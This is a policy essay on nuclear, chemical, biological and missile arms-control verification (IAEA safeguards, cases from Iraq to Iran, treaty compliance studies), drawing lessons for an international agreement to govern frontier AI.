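The Swiss government announced in 1958 that the army should have nuclear weapons if necessary, and in 1962 voters rejected a constitutional ban by about two to one. The plans then stalled for lack of money and urgency, especially after a scandal over the cost of new fighter aircraft. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1977.

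Robichaud thinks a global norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more than guarantees, controls and sanctions. The Swedish debate gives this view some support, since many opponents of the bomb there objected on moral grounds, but the Swiss votes do not support it. It is also hard to separate a norm from the interests behind it, because a government that has decided the bomb is too expensive will often say that it is also wrong.

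Forecasters of the time wrongly assumed that countries would build atomic weapons if they could. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make them had yet resisted the temptation. Today only nine countries have them, and Robichaud counts about two dozen others that keep some of the means to make them. Many governments weighed the bomb's cost against its benefits and decided against it. Frontier AI is likely to tempt more governments, because it offers profits and public services as well as military power.

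### What a single case can prove

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the period they study as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to give more weight to how officials thought and made decisions than to how things turned out. The documents are good evidence that fear of exposure, confidence in a lead and disputes over the order of steps can each obstruct an agreement, but not of how often they prevent one. The NPT's effect is hard to isolate because security guarantees, pressure, trade, norms and the treaty itself all grew stronger in the same decades, and we cannot observe those decades without the treaty.

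Agreement took a long time. The IAEA was founded 11 years after the consultants' plan, and the NPT took effect 24 years after it. By 1959 the world had gone from fewer than 20 nuclear weapons to more than 10,000, and by 1964 four more countries had tested a bomb. Robichaud is encouraged that weak rules grew stronger over three decades, usually after a shock such as India's 1974 test. That slow improvement was possible because nobody used a nuclear weapon in the meantime. Whether AI rivals would have as long to correct a weak first agreement depends on how quickly the technology becomes dangerous.

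The United States and the Soviet Union also never gave each other, between 1946 and 1970, what Baruch and Gromyko had argued about. They agreed to keep the bomb from other countries. The closest parallel in AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous systems away from everyone else. The two countries might well find that in their interest, but it would not slow the race between them.

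## Inspection and cheating: Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran

The IAEA applies safeguards in about 180 countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, and its Board of Governors has found only six of them in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The low number is hard to interpret, because most of the other countries never wanted a bomb. We can learn more from the serious cases, which show what inspectors can miss and how other governments respond. South Africa is also worth studying, because it built bombs in secret and later asked inspectors to confirm that it had given them up.

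### How safeguards work

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, it must send the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. An older rule let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the plant.

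The accounting resembles a shop's stock-taking. Operators record everything that enters or leaves each part of a plant, and about once a year they measure what is actually there. The gap between the records and the measurement is the material unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and then measures 88 kg, 2 kg is missing. This doesn't prove theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact. Inspectors can count the fuel rods at a reactor, but a large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kg. The accounts alone would not show that enough plutonium for one bomb was missing.

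Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved fuel. As long as these stay in place, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge and does not have to measure everything again. When inspectors visit, they compare records with stocks, take their own measurements and send samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces with a cloth, which can pick up tiny particles from enrichment work that ended years earlier.

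The agency uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the type that sustains an explosion, makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises its share, usually to about 90 percent for weapons. The figures allow for some waste during manufacture, and a skilled team may need less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

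Inspectors aim to notice that a significant quantity of nuclear material is missing before a country could turn it into a bomb. A country could do that within weeks with highly enriched uranium, so the goal is to detect a loss of this material within one month, according to an IAEA report in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. The goal is three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because both need much more work.

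When inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask the government to explain it. The agency can request a special inspection of a place the country has not declared, but it cannot get in without the government's cooperation. The director general reports unresolved problems to the agency's 35-member Board, which can find the country in non-compliance by a vote that no member can veto. The Board then reports the breach to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its technical help, but compulsory sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

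### Iraq: correct accounts and a secret programme

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. It declared research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors visited about twice a year. Israel did not trust these inspections, and in June 1981 it bombed a reactor that France was building at the site, although the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq then began a secret enrichment programme that eventually employed several thousand people.

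Iraq's main enrichment method used huge magnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The United States had used it during the Second World War and later published much of the design, because it seemed too wasteful for anyone to copy. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had warned in 1946 that inspectors might miss plants that worked on unfamiliar principles, and Iraq showed that inspectors could also miss plants that used an old, abandoned method.

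Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings inspectors visited. In practice, inspectors went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and Iraq's accounts of that material were correct. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash project to take highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build one bomb before inspectors could react. Inspectors checked the fuel in November and found it all there. American bombing interrupted the project two months later.

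The programme was exposed only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector described the magnets, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance the following month. Even with their new powers, inspectors did not learn about the crash project until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

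The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit and take samples at other buildings on nuclear sites and at some places elsewhere, usually with 24 hours' notice. They still can't search wherever they like. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 countries have one in force, but Iran does not.

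### North Korea: caught, and then armed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon plant. Plutonium decays slowly, so chemists can estimate when it was separated. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and it had probably made more than it declared.

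American satellite photographs then revealed two waste sites that North Korea had tried to disguise. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, less than a year after the first inspections. The agency had learned from Iraq, and it caught the breach quickly by combining its own samples with another country's intelligence.

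The Security Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. China abstained and opposed sanctions, partly because it did not want its neighbour to collapse. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but chose to negotiate because it feared a war that would devastate Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

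The arrangement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a second secret programme, this time to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test. By 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests.

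The 1994 deal probably delayed North Korea's bomb, because it stopped a working reactor from producing more plutonium. But the country kept the reactor and the scientists, so it could resume quickly. Its leaders also seem to have decided that a bomb was worth more to them than any reward on offer. Sanctions could not easily change that decision, because North Korea traded so little, and especially because its largest trading partner was reluctant to enforce them.

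### South Africa: proving that the bombs were gone

South Africa built its bombs outside the NPT, using uranium it enriched at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from both superpowers stopped a planned test. The programme continued, and by 1989 South Africa had six bombs and was working on a seventh.

F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, told engineers to dismantle the bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Soviet influence was fading, and he wanted to end his country's isolation. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material. De Klerk did not announce that the country had built bombs until March 1993.

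IAEA inspectors had to establish that South Africa had declared everything, which is much harder than checking that a known stock is still in place. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, estimated how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared the estimate with what the government had handed over. The two amounts did not match exactly, partly because some uranium was in waste that was hard to measure. The inspectors also visited the former weapons buildings and watched workers make the test shafts unusable. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

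That took about two years, even though the government had opened its sites and records and wanted the inspectors to succeed. The inspectors could also track a physical quantity, since uranium that went into the plant had to end up somewhere. The case suggests that a country that really wants to disarm can convince others that it has, but it offers little guidance on how to make a country disarm.

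### Iran and the year of warning

Iran, an NPT member since 1970, hid its enrichment work for about 17 years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council told Iran to stop certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when Iran did not. Russia and China voted for the sanctions.

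The sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran did not have to abandon enrichment. The negotiators tried to keep it about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that others would have time to respond if it cheated. This breakout time depends on the amount of enrichment work and the machines available to do it:

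breakout time = work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. Each of Iran's basic centrifuges could do about 0.9 units a year, and the agreement let Iran use 5,060 of them. At that rate, enriching enough for one bomb would have taken about 1.1 years. Before the agreement, Iran had some 19,000 centrifuges installed and a large stock of partly enriched uranium, and American officials put its breakout time at two to three months.

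The stock matters because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. Iran therefore agreed not to enrich above 3.67 percent and to keep only a small stock. If it had started with uranium at 60 percent, it would have needed fewer than 100 units of work for one bomb, and the same 5,060 machines could in principle have finished in about a week. These figures exclude the time to build the bomb itself.

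The deal also gave inspectors better access. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, let inspectors monitor centrifuge factories, and accepted a 24-day deadline for settling disputes over suspected sites. Five votes on an eight-member commission could require access, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block it.

The negotiators also found a way around the Security Council veto. Under Resolution 2231, whose text is in the *NPT Briefing Book*, any party to the deal could complain that another was seriously failing to keep it. The Council then had 30 days to vote to keep the old sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. A permanent member could veto continued relief but could not block the "snapback", as diplomats called the return of sanctions.

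Inspection was working when the agreement began to fall apart in 2018. Inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, but the United States, the strongest party, no longer wanted the deal and withdrew. According to Wasil, President Trump's administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and lacked adequate inspection. The United States reimposed its sanctions, and Iran lost much of what it had gained by complying. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras.

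### The bombing and the lost uranium

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly over past secret work. Inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites, and the agency concluded that three of these sites had belonged to an organised secret programme until the early 2000s. According to the Board's resolution in the *NPT Briefing Book*, Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that were not technically credible. The agency could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed into declared stocks or kept hidden.

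Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, a day after Iran declared it. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

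The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. They also left inspectors unable to account for its most dangerous material. The IAEA estimates that just before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the enriched uranium is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it has not been able to check.

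Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's translation of an IAEA report. A new war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were attacked again, but The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports that there have been no major strikes on them since June 2025.

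The IAEA said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within a month but has gone 17 months without being able to check, so its statement reflects a lack of access rather than a finding that Iran is building a bomb. Its only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

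Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador had argued in September that the strikes made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran may be using the danger as an excuse, but the danger is real. On 4 September Trump told reporters that the United States might "very soon" hit a fortified site near Natanz.

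The timing of the attacks has also given Iran an argument against the inspectors. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that the 2025 bombing began a day after the Board's finding, and the 2026 war began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. This does not prove that either document caused a war, since attacks on that scale take more than a day to prepare. But a country deciding whether to admit inspectors can now see that an attack may follow their findings, which is the kind of exposure Coe and Vaynman describe.

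### Sanctions returned, but not the agreement behind them

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September nine members of the Council voted against a resolution to continue sanctions relief, and the old sanctions returned on 28 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals, among other things. The mechanism worked as intended, and Russia and China could not veto it.

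Both countries refuse to recognise the result. In a joint letter with Iran, they argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and had no right to use the mechanism, and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The Europeans reply that they followed the written procedure exactly. On 2 December 2026, Iran's UN envoy still denied that the Council or the IAEA had any mandate left under the resolution, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

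Sanctions also need monitoring, and the veto still applies to that. The committee that oversees the Iran sanctions cannot work because Council members have not agreed on a chair. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight experts UN officials had proposed for a monitoring panel. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Russia had already ended the equivalent panel for North Korea in March 2024. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) notes that Western governments may set up their own team for Iran, as they did for North Korea.

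The IAEA's Board did not formally report the 2025 breach to the Council until 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. Ali Vaez, of the International Crisis Group, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in an interview with AFP, because Russia and China would block any action. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, went to the Council and asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but inspectors were still waiting for it a month later.

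### Finding a breach and acting on it

The time between each step varied widely:

| Case | Secret work began | Others found out | Board found a breach | Security Council sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 1982 | 1991 | July 1991 | Already in force over Kuwait |
| North Korea | About 1989 | 1992 | April 1993 | October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iran's enrichment | About 1985 | 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006 |
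| Iran's three undeclared sites | Before the early 2000s | Mostly from 2019 | June 2025 | No new ones; old ones returned by snapback |

North Korea is the only one of these cases in which inspectors at declared sites found the first solid evidence of cheating. A defector and a war exposed Iraq's programme, and an exile group exposed Iran's. Inspectors are still useful because few governments believe a rumour from exiles until someone neutral has checked it. Inspecting declared sites also means that a government that wants to cheat has to build a second, secret industry, which costs more and gives spies more to find.

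Better detection did not reliably bring faster punishment. The agency caught North Korea much sooner than Iraq, but Iraq had lost a war and could not resist, while North Korea had China's backing and artillery that could hit Seoul. Iran's two referrals make a closer comparison because they involve the same country and the same Council. Russia and China supported sanctions in 2006. By 2026 the inspectors' evidence mattered less than the quarrel between the governments receiving it. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, where Britain accuses it of using Iranian-designed drones, and both Russia and China opposed the United States on the whole question.

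Wasil draws three lessons for an AI agency from the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart. The agency could provide trusted technical information, as the IAEA did during the Iranian investigations of the 2000s. It could not make up for a loss of political support, because a major power may leave an agreement or protect an ally. Its founders should expect periods of both good compliance and friction, so they should use an agreement to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, without counting on it to last forever.

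Later events have weakened the last lesson the most. In November 2024, Wasil could still point out that other countries supported the Iran deal after the American withdrawal, which suggested that an agreement might survive in a weakened form, but within a year the deal had ended. Its main limits had held for about three years, from 2016 to 2019, far less than the decades that MIRI thinks the research might take. Other nuclear bargains have lasted much longer, so the Iranian case shows that an agreement can fail quickly, but it is not an estimate of how long an AI agreement would survive.

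### Inspectors whom everyone believes

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers what the bombing of Iran means for AI. He writes that an AI agency would need access to large data centres and a reputation for neutral expertise. Iran was bombed even though, in his view, the IAEA largely had comparable access and a similar reputation, and almost nobody disputed its main conclusions about the country. He thinks an agency can establish facts but cannot tell governments what to do when somebody refuses to follow the rules.

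Brundage also describes a "last mile" that is hard to inspect. Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about this. He expects the same problem with AI. An agency might monitor the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Iran's deal allowed about a year for diplomacy, while some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes. Brundage admits that nobody knows how short that time would be, and he suggests using AI auditors to help inspectors keep up.

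Brundage's argument needs correcting on one point. The IAEA's access in Iran was already poor by June 2025. It had lost its access under the Additional Protocol and many of its cameras, so the attack was not a fair test of full inspection. Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. Iraq is stronger evidence for his conclusion. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded within two weeks, and American search teams later confirmed the inspectors' finding.

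Brundage still favours an IAEA for AI. Most governments want to stop terrorists from making biological weapons with AI, for example, and an agency could assure each of them that the others were taking basic precautions. It would help least when one government thinks a forbidden capability would make it safer and another thinks the same capability would put it in mortal danger.

### Who could punish the United States or China

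Every country in these cases was much weaker than the powers that confronted it. The most likely parties to an AI agreement are the United States and China, and either could veto any Security Council measure against itself. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could still make findings against them, because the IAEA's Board decides by vote and passed its Iran resolution over Russian and Chinese objections. MIRI's draft would remove this advantage by letting the United States and China block findings against themselves.

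Neither the United States nor China has a good record of accepting verdicts against it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the decision void.

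Other countries could act without the Council. Belfield's plan would deny advanced chips to countries that avoid inspection, which could hurt China but would be hard to use against the United States. American companies design most of the chips, and the foreign firms that make them or supply the machinery are in countries that depend on American protection. Those countries would have to weigh AI safety against their own defence. Force is even less plausible. Israel and the United States bombed a country without nuclear weapons, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war.

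That leaves the two governments to punish each other, by restricting trade or by resuming the work they had agreed to stop. Iran's snapback suggests how they might do this without a vote that the guilty party could block. For example, they could agree to share chips or other benefits in instalments, each released only if both governments confirmed that they were satisfied. But either government could stop the instalments dishonestly, as the United States ended Iran's sanctions relief in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

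## Comparing many treaties: which are agreed and which are kept

The IAEA's history covers one technology and one way of inspecting it. Governments have banned or limited other weapons through treaties that have no inspectors, allow inspectors into private factories, or let each side count the other's missiles. Comparing these treaties gives some idea of what inspection adds. Researchers have also used statistics to test whether treaties, sanctions and offers of technology change what governments do.

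### Germ weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

Governments accepted such weak rules partly because they thought little was at stake. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered these weapons unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

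The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of them through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the plant. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

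Members then tried to add inspections. Between 1995 and 2001 they negotiated a protocol under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to randomly chosen ones, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but would learn secrets about American defences against germ weapons and about American companies. Drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A visitor could learn a lot from a plant's layout, and a swab of its equipment might reveal a valuable microbe.

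This objection had some merit. A vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons factory, and a few germs can quickly grow into a large stock, so inspectors have no equivalent of the IAEA's uranium accounts to check. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the visits would have exposed a lot while providing little reassurance. America's European allies still wanted the protocol, because a government that expects visits has to spend more on hiding its work and may make mistakes.

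The American government accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping germ weapons programmes today. Both deny it, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system that could settle the matter. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention could serve as the legal basis for making sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, but predicts that governments will find it hard to agree on any new duty.

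### Chemical weapons: inspectors in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch countries destroy their declared stocks and routinely visit commercial chemical plants. The United States destroyed the last declared stock in July 2023.

Chemical companies worried about trade secrets too, yet the main American trade association supported the convention. The industry helped write the inspection rules, which let a plant cover equipment or papers unrelated to banned chemicals. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify it. Drug companies had no similar trade penalty to give them a reason to want the biological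 protocol. If an AI agreement restricted trade with outsiders, AI companies might lobby for inspection as the chemical companies did.

The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. The possibility of an inspection may be enough to deter cheating. But a government that demands one may have to reveal what its spies know, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and invites a demand in return. The longer nobody uses the right, the more hostile using it would seem. MIRI's draft for AI allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, and this record suggests governments might request very few.

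Syria shows what the inspectors could do once a country had a strong reason to admit them. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve gas sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed all the declared chemicals by June 2014, during a civil war.

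But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces later attacked with chlorine, and in 2017 they used sarin again. A joint team from the UN and the inspectors' organisation blamed the government for several attacks, and Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate later that year. In 2018 the convention's members voted to let the organisation say who was responsible for attacks, which Russia could not block. Its findings led the members to suspend Syria's privileges in 2021, but President Assad kept the remaining weapons until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government has since let inspectors visit sites that his government had concealed.

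The inspectors removed most of a large arsenal and later identified the culprit, but they could not stop the attacks. The threat of bombing got them into the country. Nobody could credibly threaten the United States or China in the same way.

### Missiles: rivals who inspected each other

The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for an agreement between the United States and China, because each rival accepted inspection by the other.

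| Treaty | Main limits | Checks | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange, satellites, and inspections until 2001 | The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START (1991) | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each | Data exchange, satellites, a dozen kinds of inspection, shared signals from missile tests | Expired in December 2009 |
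| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each | Data exchange, satellites, up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026; Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 |

Under New START, the methods supported one another. Each country told the other how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, chose a missile and counted its warheads. The hosts covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each country used satellites to look for missiles outside the declared bases, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

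These treaties led to real cuts. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF treaty by 1991. But the INF treaty had two weaknesses that could also affect an AI agreement. First, it had no neutral inspector to settle disputes after inspections ended in 2001. When Washington accused Moscow in 2014 of testing a banned missile, Washington was slow to publish its evidence, and Moscow denied the charge. Second, China was not a member and built many missiles of the banned type, which the Trump administration cited as another reason to leave.

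New START's inspections ended before its limits did. The United States and Russia stopped visits in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, while at war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still respect the limits. American officials could no longer confirm the number of Russian warheads, though they saw no sign of a large breach.

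Putin offered to keep the central limits for a year after New START expired. Trump declined and said he would seek a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. In September, Kimball (2026) complained in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the administration had since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. So as of December 2026, no treaty limits how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may have, and none has ever limited China's. Older agreements still ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and nuclear weapons in orbit.

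Both sides could tolerate some uncertainty in these treaties because each had thousands of warheads. If Russia had hidden fifty more, the United States could still have destroyed it in return. An AI agreement would have much less room for error if one secret training run could give a country a lasting lead.

### Why good compliance can mislead

Most governments keep most of their treaties, usually without anyone using punishment to make them comply. Some scholars, among them the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that punishment matters little. They argued that countries break rules mostly because the rules are vague, the countries lack the money or officials to carry them out, or circumstances have changed, so treaty members should respond to violations with advice, help and openness. The Chayeses thought openness also deters deliberate cheating, because a country that expects to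 be caught expects to gain less from it.

The record of compliance is weaker support for this than it seems. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, using a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more in her own district than in one that still pays for rehearsals. But orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

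If a country promises only what it would have done anyway, it will have a perfect record of compliance even though the treaty changed nothing. This is the selection problem. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, which they define as how far it requires its members to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

They show why depth matters with a model of two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 percent without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, neither gains much by cheating, and a threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to prevent it. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments. Even if any breach would end the deal forever, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how patient the countries are, but the pattern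 matches the repeated game described earlier.

Governments seem to act on this logic. In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and enforcement is 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

MIRI's halt would require an extremely large change from current practice, since it caps training at about a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025. The good record of ordinary treaties is therefore very weak evidence that countries would keep it. A promise to test models before release would be much easier to keep, especially for companies that already test them. Even years of perfect compliance with that promise would not show that the same companies would stop training when an agreement required it.

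### Whether the NPT prevented bombs

The selection problem also affects the NPT, since many of its members never wanted a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* found direct evidence of selection among all 109 countries that could join a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons. Countries with military conflicts or nuclear resources, which have more reason or ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify. Countries that expected conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, so fear can also lead a country to join.

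The best-known attempt to solve the problem for the NPT is Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes their method, which treats each country in each year as one case. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT, based on what they could measure about the country. They then matched very similar cases in which one country was a member and the other was not.

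In the matched cases, a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. If those risks stayed the same for ten years, about half of the outsiders and 11 percent of the members would pursue nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Lupu give two reasons why the Nonproliferation Treaty might work, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The treaty gives countries information about what others are doing, which gives them more to lose by cheating, and it affects their domestic politics.

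Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A leader who secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it and may also avoid the treaty, so two countries with the same wealth, enemies and reactors could still differ in whether their leaders want a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their result the most credible statistical answer so far but thinks the question may be impossible to settle statistically. Of 13 earlier studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

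The number of cases is also small. A study may contain thousands of country-years, but only a few dozen governments ever seriously considered a bomb, and their programmes were secret. Taiwan, for example, began its work before it ratified the NPT and continued afterwards. Whether that counts as one failure of the treaty, several or none depends on how a researcher dates the programme. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tested the explanations scholars had proposed and found that few explained the pattern of proliferation well and even fewer helped to predict it.

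The NPT probably reduced the number of countries that tried to build bombs, but we should not put much weight on the estimated size of the effect. The estimate covers the treaty together with everything that came with it, including inspectors and the threat of punishment, so it does not show that a promise alone would have had the same effect.

### The sanctions nobody had to impose

Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program, and they only slowed Iran's. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such cases make sanctions look weaker than they are, because we overlook the countries that never started a program for fear of sanctions.

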